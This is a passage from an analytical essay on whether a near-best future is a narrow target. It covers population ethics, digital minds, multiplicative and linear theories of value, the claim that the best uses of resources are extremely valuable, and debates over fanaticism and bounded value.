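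They call the optimistic position "easygoing liberalism". Its supporters care mainly that people can live the lives they want, so they think wealth and individual freedom are more or less enough for a mostly-great future. To answer them, a critic has to identify flaws that would remain even if everyone were rich and got most of what they wanted for themselves.

*No Easy Eutopia* lists thirteen kinds of flaw. Some are fairly familiar. For example, a society might tolerate too much suffering out of respect for autonomy, or ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs. It might fill the future with nearly identical lives, or make its values permanent before anybody has thought hard about them. Worrying about moral error could also become a flaw if it made people so cautious and meddlesome that they stifled freedom. Three of the cases best show how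 a flaw could be both enormous and easy to miss.

**Population size and quality.** Population ethics is the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. Variable-value views combine the total with the average.

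Suppose a civilisation can support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. Total wellbeing is 10 trillion in the first case and 50 trillion in the second, so on the total view the smaller population achieves only a fifth of the possible value. On a critical-level view with the level set at 10, the smaller population is worth 9 trillion and the larger one minus 50 trillion, since each of its members falls 5 short. Either choice therefore loses most or all of the achievable value on one of the two views.

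People in either society would have little to complain about. Everyone in the smaller population would be very happy and wouldn't miss the people who never existed, while everyone in the larger one would be glad to be alive.

The length of lives raises a similar problem. People might create digital minds to do a single task and then shut them down, so that a million happy hours belonged to a million brief lives instead of one long one. On a critical-level view, each of those lives could fall below the threshold however pleasant it was, and a future full of them could be worse than nothing. A society can't avoid such problems by picking a theory without drawbacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that impossibility theorems show no theory of population ethics satisfies every condition that seems obvious.

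**Digital beings.** If minds can run on computers, they may come to vastly outnumber biological people, so a mistake about how to treat them would affect most of the beings in existence. Humans might own them and use them as they like, as they now do with software. The digital beings might not suffer, but their lives could be far worse than they might have been. It might also be wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its work. If shutting down or heavily altering such a being amounts to death, and death is bad in itself, society would be doing this harm on an enormous scale.

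Giving digital beings full rights, including the vote, is also risky because their numbers could grow much faster than the human population, so they would soon hold most of the votes and control most of society. If human values are distinctively important, that could mean losing nearly everything worthwhile. Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe how people might make either mistake. People might reach the wrong moral view, or reach the right one but not care enough to act on it. They might find it convenient to believe that digital beings are mere tools, and AI advisers trained to agree might encourage them. Or a minority might see the problem but lack the votes to fix it.

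Common-sense utopia already excludes the worst of this, because it is defined as a future in which non-biological beings suffer very little. The remaining concerns are the loss of better lives, death, ownership and political control. There are also compromises between treating these beings as property and granting them full citizenship, such as legal protection without the vote or limits on copying. Some of these might do tolerably well on several moral views, so the claim that no option is safe seems weaker here than for population.

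**The wrong theory of wellbeing.** Hedonists think that how well a life goes depends only on conscious experience. Objective list theorists think it also depends on goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, whether or not they feel good. Preference-satisfactionists think it depends on getting what you want. At present the theories have similar practical implications, because money, education and health usually help on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points and then diverge. People built the theories to fit familiar lives, so their agreement about those lives is little evidence that they would agree about unfamiliar ones.

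An advanced civilisation might fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss with no real autonomy or growth. On an objective list theory, that future would lack nearly everything of value. The civilisation might instead fill the future with people who strive, learn and love one another. A hedonist could consider this a tremendous waste of resources that might have produced far more bliss. In either case, the inhabitants would probably approve of their own world, because they feel wonderful or because they have the things they value.

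These cases make it plausible that a pleasant future could contain a mistake that removes most of its value. They don't show how likely a society is to avoid every such mistake. On Williams's figures, the chance of avoiding them all is 46%, far above the 1% that would make the target narrow. With thirteen independent questions, that chance would fall to 1% only if the risk of such a mistake on each question were about 30% (0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01). The risk may be that high for questions on which philosophers remain split and most people have no opinion, but the historical record doesn't establish this.

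### Earlier arguments that value is fragile

The idea that a good future is easy to ruin is older than *No Easy Eutopia*. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, argues that a future not shaped by values inherited in detail from humans would contain almost nothing of worth. In his view, human values have many parts, and a powerful agent that lacked only one of them could create a worthless future.

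Boredom is Yudkowsky's best-known example. An agent without it might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. The agent would not notice its mistake, because the human taste for novelty came from our particular evolution, and other intelligent minds need not share it. An agent that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not real discoveries or real people, might retreat into permanent illusion. One that valued everything except consciousness might make genuine discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky writes that "a single blow and all value shatters", though he allows that not every blow would do this.

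One reply, *On the fragility of values*, accepts that leaving something out can be disastrous but denies that values are fragile in general. If an agent maximises human values plus some unrelated goal, and that goal can cause only losses that are small by the standards of human values, the resulting world will still be good. On this view, values are fairly robust once somebody has spelled them out fully, and the danger lies in defining them. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, objects instead that real systems may not make the sort of error that removes a whole component. Machine-learning systems trained to produce faces almost never leave out the nose, even though one could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks badly wrong.

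Yudkowsky is concerned about an agent whose goals don't come from humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill's flawed societies can be run by humans throughout, with human values intact. Keeping boredom, love and consciousness would not make up for choosing the wrong population size. Moorhouse and MacAskill also count smaller losses, since a future falls short of mostly-great when it misses half the value of a best feasible future, whereas the futures in Yudkowsky's examples lose practically all of it.

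In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why fragility should apply between humans and machines but not between one human and another. The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen is called "extremal Goodhart". Two sets of values can agree closely over familiar options, because those options shaped both. A very powerful agent searches a far larger range for the option that is best by its own values, and the two sets may no longer agree over that range. The option it picks could then be no better by the other set of values than one chosen at random.

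The same argument applies to humans. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering, about most ordinary choices. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might want slightly different kinds of bliss. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that people can't trust anyone else's values, and perhaps not even their own, which might change slightly when they read a book.

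Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion and uses it to question the assumptions behind it. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do much better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. Much of the trouble comes from imagining a single agent that has total control and pushes its values to the extreme. People have never had to trust one another that far, because they live with checks and balances.

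That is also the main difference from *No Easy Eutopia*. Carlsmith's version depends on someone pursuing a slightly wrong goal with enormous force. In the later essay, value could be lost even in a peaceful society with power spread widely, simply because nobody was trying to work out what is best. Dividing power would ease Carlsmith's worry, but it wouldn't settle how large the population should be or what makes a life go well.

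### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If so, a single low factor would greatly reduce the total value. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021.

In the toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so it averages 0.5. With five factors, the expected value of the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48.

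Moorhouse and MacAskill treat 0.48 as the best feasible future here, although elsewhere they define it as the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64 by a calculation that is not theirs. A mostly-great future would then need a product of at least 0.32. Only about 0.6% of futures reach that, so the target is narrow by the 1% standard. However, the share rises to about 1.5% with four factors and about 4% with three. Whether the target counts as narrow therefore depends on the number of factors, and five is only an illustrative choice.

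The way the factors combine matters even more, as the same kind of calculation shows:

| Assumption about the five factors | Expected value | 99.99th percentile | Share reaching half of that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent, each from 0 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, all five always equal, each from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Multiplied, independent, each from 0.5 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 8% |
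| Averaged, independent, each from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

The factors are unlikely to be independent. A society with honest debate and good institutions would probably do better than others on many questions, and a society run by fanatics would do worse on many. If the factors are perfectly correlated, expected value rises more than fivefold, even though each factor's average is unchanged. In the online discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, Moorhouse cites this as a reason for hope, because anything that makes the factors more correlated could greatly improve the future. The threshold for a mostly-great future also rises, to 0.5, but about 13% of futures now meet it.

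The third row uses a different optimistic assumption, that abundance and freedom guarantee a score of at least half on every factor. About 8% of futures would then be mostly-great, even if the factors were independent.

In the last row, value is the average of the factors, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and mostly-great futures are the usual result. Some factors do seem to multiply, though. Without consciousness, for instance, there is no happiness for the other goods to improve. It is less clear that diversity works this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of ideal, but many people would still think it worth a good deal.

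Their comparison with individual lives is also consistent with flaws reducing value less severely than multiplication would. They suggest that a person who has severe depression but everything else in life may have a level of wellbeing closer to the median than to the best lives. That is a large loss, but the median is not close to zero.

Multiplication also assumes that each flaw affects the whole civilisation. Different parts of a civilisation can have different flaws, and the values of those parts then add. If half of its resources went to happiness machines and half to rich human lives, and value were proportional to resources, the civilisation would score roughly 0.5 whether the hedonists or the objective list theorists were right.

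The model is also too optimistic in making every future better than extinction, since people might spread suffering wildlife to other planets or abuse vast numbers of digital beings. If a single factor were equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the expected value of the product would be zero. Multiplication can't easily handle several such factors, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a future with cruelty to both animals and digital minds could count as good.

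The other correction is to the value that futures are measured against. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future using all futures, including those in which people deliberately aim at what is best, but they judge whether the target is narrow using only futures without that effort. If there is a better than one in ten thousand chance that people aim at the target and get all five factors almost perfectly right, the best feasible future is worth nearly 1. In the basic model, fewer than one in a thousand futures without that effort then reach half that value.

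Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the summary, argues that fixing one factor achieves little if value depends on a great many independent factors, because the rest are still wrong and the future remains an extreme failure. Raising its value from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but it gains almost nothing compared with securing a future that would otherwise go well. MacAskill replies that this is true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five. If all five stand at 0.5, perfecting one raises the product from about 0.03 to 0.06. If the other four are already at 1, the same change raises the product from 0.5 to 1. He concludes that there may be most to gain when there are fairly few factors.

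### Why a near-best future looks close

If near-best futures are so hard to reach, it is puzzling that common-sense utopia seems so close to one. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to good fortune. Someone thinks a certain job would make their life almost perfect. They get it and life improves, but they soon notice how much else could be better. People who moved into common-sense utopia might likewise find it a huge improvement and still see a lot of room for more. If this kept happening, they would eventually realise that the best futures were much further away than they had thought.

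Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the comparison wrongly suggests people would always feel what was missing, when the most worrying flaws leave everyone content. Future people might even engineer their own preferences, or their children's, so that mediocre circumstances delight them.

They conclude that the treadmill is a reason to think mostly-great futures are harder to achieve than they seem. But people who grew up in a best feasible future would also get used to it and see room for improvement, so this reaction doesn't show how far people are from the best. Getting used to good things can also make people undervalue them, in which case the newcomers' first judgement of common-sense utopia might be more accurate than their later one. The treadmill does explain why a near-best future could look close even if it were not. This weakens one reason for an easygoing view but gives little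 support to a fussy one.

People can also want improvements to a future without giving it a low score. A citizen of common-sense utopia might have a long list of complaints and still think a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction is a bad bet, in which case they value their world above 0.5.

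## Theories on which value grows with resources

Common-sense utopia could avoid all these flaws and still score close to zero on some theories of value, mainly because it is small. A hundred billion people living around one star would use almost none of the matter and energy that humanity could reach. On these theories, whatever the rest might have supported is a loss.

Total utilitarianism is the standard example. It takes the total view of populations, so each additional happy planet adds as much value as the first. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* classes it as an unbounded linear theory. A theory is unbounded if it sets no limit, even in principle, on how good a world could be. It is linear if the most value a civilisation could achieve grows in proportion to the resources it controls (space, time, matter and energy).

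In practice, value is only roughly proportional to resources. A colony of a thousand people can't support as much specialisation as a large economy, so doubling a small civilisation might more than double the good it can do. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that such effects even out at very large scales, where one part of the universe is much like another.

They also consider theories on which value has no limit but doesn't grow in proportion to resources. If value grew faster than resources, it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner, which they find very implausible. If it grew more slowly, they think the theory would have most of the problems of both linear theories and theories with an upper limit.

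### Separability

On a linear theory, the value of the future is the sum of the values of large parcels of space and time. Each parcel contributes the same value whatever the others contain, a property philosophers call separability. A flourishing galaxy, for example, adds the same amount whether its neighbours are full of life or empty. A parcel can be as large as a planet over its whole history, so its value can still depend on how people in the same society relate to one another.

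Separability is compatible with the diminishing returns of everyday life. A second house adds less to its owner's wellbeing than the first. A linear theory requires only that a given amount of wellbeing, or of whatever else is valuable in itself, count for no less when there is already a lot of it far away.

If each parcel of resources adds to total value independently of the others, some arrangement of matter and energy yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best possible future contains as many copies of that arrangement as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief and simple moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" as a placeholder name for it. If classical hedonism is right, valorium is the computing material that generates the most pleasure per joule.

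To many people, a billion copies of one perfect planet will seem worth less than a billion different planets, and Moorhouse and MacAskill list a future of nearly identical lives as a possible moral catastrophe. A separable theory can value variety within a parcel but not between parcels, so anyone who cares about variety on the largest scale has to reject linear theories. Separability does have the advantage that we can work out what is best here without knowing what distant civilisations are doing.

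### Why linear theories are fussy

If a best feasible future turns every reachable resource into valorium, any other future's score is the share of those resources it uses multiplied by the value it gets per unit, as a fraction of valorium's value per unit.

| Future | Share of resources used | Value per unit, compared with valorium | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal society that fills the Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | 100% | 0.00000000005 |
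| A civilisation in every reachable galaxy that makes pleasant but ordinary use of them | 100% | 10% | 0.1 |
| A civilisation that does fairly well on both counts | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| A civilisation that does very well on both counts | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |

A mostly-great future has to do well on both counts, and even 70% on each falls just short. The scores in the table are a little low, because even a best feasible future might waste some resources. If that future achieved only half of the possible value, every score would double.

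Using most of the reachable universe may be easier than using it for what is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a surviving humanity would probably settle other star systems, so default futures might become enormous without anyone trying to do what is best. On a linear theory, common-sense utopia would still score near zero, because Moorhouse and MacAskill take it to stay within the solar system. But for the default futures that spread, most of the dispute is about what people would do with the resources.

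Moorhouse and MacAskill find it very plausible that only a small fraction of likely uses of resources would produce even half as much value per unit as the best use. They expect value per unit to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve and the top few can dwarf the rest. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries all follow this pattern. These examples show that fat tails are common, but they are weak evidence about intrinsic value because they concern money, people, attention and the price of producing health.

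Mostly-great futures would be rare even without a fat tail if nearly every likely use of resources were 40% as efficient as valorium. But a civilisation that filled the universe in this way would score 0.4, and it would be odd to call that future ruined. Under the 50% threshold test for lock-in, making it permanent would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity's chance of a near-best future had been above two-thirds. For an ordinary future that scored 0.001, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough. Whether lock-in is a catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how far ordinary uses fall short of the best.

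### Extremity of the Best

MacAskill and Assadi examine the much stronger claim that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. They call this Extremity of the Best. If it is true, almost any future, however pleasant, would be worth next to nothing compared with the enormously good future of a civilisation that made valorium.

Their exact version uses three probability distributions:

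- *D* is the distribution of efficiency over future uses of resources that present evidence best supports, assuming no extinction in the near term.
- *D*\* is *D* restricted to positive values, without any uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of *D*.
- *D*° is *D* restricted to uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in *D*.

Extremity of the Best is true if the best uses, drawn from *D*°, are on average more than a thousand times as efficient as ordinary good uses, drawn from *D*\*. Harmful uses don't affect the comparison, because *D*\* excludes them.

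To illustrate the definition with invented numbers, suppose 0.2% of likely uses produce 10,000 units of value each, 1% produce 100 units, and the rest produce 1 unit. Without the top group, the average is about 2 units, or one five-thousandth of the best, so the claim is true. If 10% of uses produce 100 units instead of 1%, the average rises to about 11 units, just over a thousandth of the best, and the claim is false. A modest number of fairly good uses is therefore enough to make the claim false, even though the best use is no worse and nine in ten uses still produce very little.

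MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about Extremity of the Best. *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill co-wrote a few months earlier, confidently claims that the target is narrow on a linear theory. The two positions are consistent because a narrow target requires only that few likely uses of resources are at least half as good as the best. If ordinary uses were typically a tenth as good, the target would easily count as narrow, but Extremity of the Best would be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

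### Possible uses and likely uses

The two works disagree about one argument. *No Easy Eutopia* supports the claim about efficiency in a footnote, on the grounds that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. MacAskill and Assadi accept this premise but call the inference spurious. Almost every way of arranging matter fails to produce a working car, but it doesn't follow that General Motors will probably fail to produce one. People choose how to use resources, and the uses they are likely to choose are a minuscule fraction of the possible ones.

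This removes an easy argument for fat tails but doesn't show that the likely uses of resources are good. General Motors makes cars because it is trying to. In a default future, people mostly try to get what they want, so the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that what they want is close to what is best. If hedonism is true and people want gardens and grandchildren, they could get everything they want and still produce far less value than if they had turned their resources into valorium.

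MacAskill and Assadi think it is hard to say much about the likely distribution by reasoning alone, but they identify a few constraints. Efficiency can be negative, since people can use resources to create suffering. That rules out the standard fat-tailed distributions, which allow only positive values. Physics also limits how much computation a unit of energy can support. If experience depends on computation, this limits how much valuable experience that energy can produce, so the tail must end somewhere. The distribution probably has a bump at each end, because some future people will try to do as much good as possible and a much smaller number may try to do as much harm as possible. Even a fat-tailed distribution might not support Extremity of the Best, since small changes in the thickness of the tail greatly change how often extreme values occur.

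### Evidence from human experience

Hedonism is the easiest theory to test, because people can compare their own experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments during his epilepsy that seemed worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating.

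A small survey is more systematic. For *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recall their two most pleasurable and two most painful experiences. Respondents rated each experience from 0 to 10, then wrote how many times more intense the top one of each kind was than the second. Of the 110 responses, 13 seemed to come from bots or people who hadn't taken the task seriously. Removing unclear and inconsistent answers left 77 responses each for pleasure and pain.

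The median ratio was 2 for both. For pleasure, the middle half of the answers ran from 1.5 to 3.5, but a few very high ones pulled the mean up to 6. In 88% of cases, people gave a higher ratio for pleasure than their own scores out of ten implied, which suggests that the usual scale compresses intense experiences. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who recalled 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The survey answers were closer to what a fat-tailed distribution would produce than a bell curve. They rescaled all the ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so this tested the shape of the distribution, not its size.

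They conclude, cautiously, that human pleasure and pain each span at least a hundredfold range. If every step between experiences doubled the intensity, seven steps would cover that range. But the survey measured only the top step, between the most intense experience and the second most intense, and the rest is extrapolation. Respondents may also have misremembered, exaggerated or struggled with ratios. Several gave a figure below 1, which taken literally means that their most intense experience was less intense than their second.

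Even if the conclusion is right, it supports Extremity of the Best only indirectly. That claim requires a thousandfold gap between the best use and an average one. A hundredfold range from the mildest human pleasure to the most intense would be too small, even though it starts from the mildest pleasure rather than an average one. To reach a factor of a thousand, one has to suppose that other kinds of mind could feel far more than people do.

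Research on perception provides some evidence against fat tails. Under Weber's law, the smallest change a person can notice is a fixed percentage of the starting level, which is why a candle that is obvious in a dark room is invisible in sunlight. On a common interpretation, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus's intensity, so each tenfold increase in intensity adds the same amount of feeling. If pleasure works this way, enormous increases in whatever produces it would bring only modest gains in pleasure.

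In *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber's Law*, Berkovich and Meiran (2024) found that when they asked undergraduates without depression about positive feelings, pleasant feelings fitted the law but unpleasant ones did not. When they asked about negative feelings, the result reversed. According to PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law*, an earlier experiment by the same pair used a very small group, almost all young women, and pictures that could produce only a limited range of emotions. We can learn little about ecstasy from such experiments.

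Weber's law might also hold within each kind of pleasure while the kinds differ enormously in intensity. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, the joy of holding your newborn child could be thousands of times greater than the pleasure of ice cream, although holding twins might not even double that joy. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy add that the law describes what people can notice. Someone in agony may not notice that the pain has grown by a few per cent, but it could still be worse than before.

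### What people would trade

MacAskill and Assadi also report straw polls in which people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They admit that a desire not to die could explain this. Two thought experiments avoid that problem. Each compares an alternative with a guaranteed ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. In the first, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years of no net wellbeing. In the second, it is three days of the best possible experience for certain, followed by no net wellbeing for the rest of the ten years.

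If wellbeing adds up, the gamble is better only if the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best of your life. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so the second alternative is better only if that experience is more than about 1,200 times better. MacAskill and Assadi think that in both cases the guarantee is intuitively better, or at least that the answer is unclear. The second case is especially useful because it involves no risk, so caution about gambling can't explain a preference for the guarantee.

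Still, this evidence concerns how the best possible experience compares with the peaks of human life, whereas Extremity of the Best concerns how it compares with the average of ordinary uses of resources. Suppose the best possible experience is 200 times better than a human peak, and ordinary uses are a tenth as good as a human peak. The guarantee is then clearly the right choice in both thought experiments, but the best experience is 2,000 times better than ordinary uses, so Extremity of the Best could still be true.

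People may also be unable to imagine how good experience could get. Evolution shaped human feelings to keep us alive and reproducing. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in minutes, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time. As a result, extreme pain is much easier to produce than extreme joy. Minds with a different origin might have joys as good as our worst pains are bad.

Other theories of wellbeing make the claim even harder to assess. On desire theories, if a being wants a wonderful life far more strongly than any human wants anything, it is unclear whether satisfying that desire is worth more or whether the being just needs more to be satisfied. On objective list theories, one would have to judge whether the deepest appreciation of beauty is more than a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset, and there seems to be no way to find out.

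Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if you are merely unsure whether efficiency is fat-tailed, your overall distribution has a fat tail, because the fat-tailed possibility accounts for nearly all the extreme values. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to be wary of a related argument, that Extremity of the Best holds on average once you allow for uncertainty. Suppose you give 1% credence to the best use being 100,000 times better than ordinary ones. That possibility alone adds 1,000 to the average ratio. A 0.01% credence in a factor of ten billion adds a million. If credence falls more slowly than the factors rise, the result depends on the most extreme possibility you include, and there is no natural place to stop. MacAskill and Assadi think this gives too much weight to theories on which value can be enormous. The same reasoning would make nearly every good thing trivial compared with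 some unlikely alternative.

### The charge of fanaticism

A linear theory looks fanatical because it prefers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems, so a utopia that stays in one of them has at most about 10⁻²² of the value of the best future, and the gamble is some 10¹⁷ times better. The gamble would still be better if the chance of success were one in a billion billion. Many people think this is enough to discredit the theory.

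Someone could accept this ranking and still hold that taking the gamble is wrong. That may make the theory less alarming to live by, but the objection remains, because the ranking itself seems wrong. The ranking also gives common-sense utopia its tiny score.

A more ambitious reply is to defend the ranking. Wilkinson (*In Defense of Fanaticism*, 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that for any guaranteed amount of value, and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning is better than the guarantee if its finite prize is large enough. In Wilkinson's main example, fanaticism implies that it is better for a donor to spend $2,000 on research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future than on malaria nets that will certainly save one life.

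Wilkinson first argues that we should put little trust in our intuitions about such cases. In experiments, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. Many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1% as zero, they will reject a gamble with a 0.001% chance of success. But this doesn't fully explain the reaction to linear theories. Most people would also refuse to give up common-sense utopia for a 30% chance of something better and a 70% chance of extinction, even though no one treats 30% as zero.

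The better argument is that the alternatives also have serious problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning by only 0.1%, so each seems an obvious improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years, and they die that night.

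Any theory of how to value gambles has one of three implications for this series. On a reckless theory, the final ticket is better than the first. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in the chance of winning. On a theory that rejects transitivity, every ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas don't recommend any of these. They think recklessness leads to problems with infinite value, since on a reckless theory any chance of an infinite prize, however small, is better than any finite guarantee. This is especially awkward for linear theories, because if an infinitely good future were possible, even a universe full of valorium would be negligible by comparison.

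Putting an upper limit on value is the most natural way to avoid recklessness, and it makes a theory timid. But the paradox alone doesn't require a choice between limiting value and accepting the linear theory's verdict on common-sense utopia. Unlike the devil's prizes, the reachable universe can't grow forever. Going from one star system to 10²² takes only 22 tenfold increases. For the chance of success to fall to 0.001% over those 22 steps, each swap would have to cut it by about 41%, which makes the swaps much less obviously attractive than the devil's.

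Suppose that value grows with the tenth root of resources. Value then has no upper limit, so the theory is reckless and implies that one should accept the devil's final ticket. But 10²² star systems would be only about 160 times as good as one, so an ideal society around one star would score about 0.006. The 0.001% gamble would then be far worse than the guarantee, so even a theory that is fanatical in Wilkinson's sense need not favor the gamble that makes linear theories look fanatical.

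The tenth-root theory's lack of separability counts against it. If each extra happy planet adds less than the last, the value of a new one depends on how many others there are, including those in the distant past and in remote galaxies. Wilkinson raises this objection against people who reject fanaticism, but it also applies to anyone who thinks that additional value counts for less and less. Someone with that view might have to study ancient Egypt to know which of two gambles is better today, because the ancient Egyptians' happiness affects how much value already exists. A linear theory avoids this problem because the background adds the same amount to both gambles.

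Philosophers still dispute how much this objection proves. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines Wilkinson's argument alongside a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, by Wilkinson, defends the premises against later objections from Russell and others. Many people would rather let ancient Egypt slightly affect their choices than regard a world of a hundred billion happy people as worth less than a 0.001% chance of a better one.

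## Theories on which an ordinary good future is nearly the best

Hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction, and raising the chance of something better to 10% would change few minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that, intuitively, they still strongly favour the utopia at those odds, even if extinction would come only after a few hundred years. The delay means that people aren't refusing the gamble just to save their own lives.

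An easygoing view also requires refusing a coin toss, as many people would. Losing the toss would deprive humanity of all its love, knowledge, art and freedom, along with every generation that would have enjoyed them. Winning would bring much more of what humanity would have had anyway, and perhaps some things that nobody can yet imagine. It is reasonable to think that the loss is bigger than the gain.

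Moorhouse and MacAskill think this judgement is mistaken but not silly. One possible explanation is that people respond weakly to scale. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* cites evidence that the amount people will pay for a charitable project often depends little on how much good it would do. If that is irrational, the same insensitivity to scale might make a galaxy of happy people seem little better than a planet of them. But someone could think carefully about the numbers and still conclude that the first flourishing civilisation matters far more than the billionth.

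### How low the ceiling must be

A theory of value is bounded if there is some level of value that no possible world could exceed. A simple formula with this property is

*v*(*q*) = *q* / (*q* + *k*).

Here *q* is the amount of good in a future, measured in common-sense utopias, so a common-sense utopia has *q* = 1. As *q* grows, *v* rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The constant *k* is the amount of good at which *v* = 1/2. The formula is only an illustration, and other curves that level off would also work.

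If *k* is a quarter, common-sense utopia scores 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. It scores 0.9 if *k* is a ninth, 0.5 if *k* is 1, and only 0.001 if *k* is about a thousand. A ceiling on value therefore isn't enough to make a theory easygoing. When the best feasible future comes close to the ceiling, common-sense utopia is mostly-great only if the ceiling is at most twice the utopia's value. If *k* were far larger than 10²², roughly the number of star systems humanity could reach, even the best feasible future would be near the bottom of the curve, and the theory would be linear in practice.

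If the ceiling on value is low, a large civilisation can come close to it even while using its resources badly. Suppose a civilisation settles all 10²² star systems but gets only a millionth of the possible good out of each. On a linear theory it scores 0.000001. But it still contains as much good as 10¹⁶ common-sense utopias, so with *k* = 1/4 it scores almost exactly 1. A civilisation that made the best use of only one star system in a billion would do just as well. On such a theory, it hardly matters how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones.

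If "happiness machines" without autonomy or growth have no value, a universe full of them is worth nothing, whether or not value has an upper limit. An easygoing view therefore has to count a wide range of things as good, and can't require a vast amount of them.

### Other reasons to be easygoing

Some values are satiable, meaning that a modest amount of resources can fulfil them almost completely. Justice may be one. Once nobody on a planet is wronging anybody else, adding a second just planet doesn't make the first more just. Knowledge may be another, because a proof only has to be discovered once. Somebody who cares mostly about such things has a reason to think value has a low upper limit, and that reason doesn't depend on intuitions about gambles. Happiness fits this pattern less well, because a person in a distant galaxy gains as much from being happy as anyone here does.

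In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a person with satiable values who wants their own "neck of the woods" to go well and nothing morally repugnant to happen in the rest of the universe. Moorhouse thinks such views are harder to defend than they look but "not totally doomed". Their defenders still need to argue that the value of the future levels off, because a person can be satisfied with a future that is far from the best.

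On liberal views, it matters mainly that people can live as they choose. One reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary suggests that the best future might be a universe packed with computers running conscious minds, each living in a world of its own choosing. Such a future would give people great freedom in how they live, and far more people could have that freedom than in common-sense utopia. Liberals who want to call the utopia nearly the best therefore also need a reason why the number of free people stops mattering.

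Person-affecting views, for example, hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and that people who never exist miss nothing. Filling more galaxies with happy people would therefore be no improvement. For the people alive today, common-sense utopia might be most of what they could hope for, and anyone who would refuse to stake such a life on a coin toss values it above 0.5. However, these views also make extinction a smaller loss, because they count only the loss to those who die and not the loss of all later generations.

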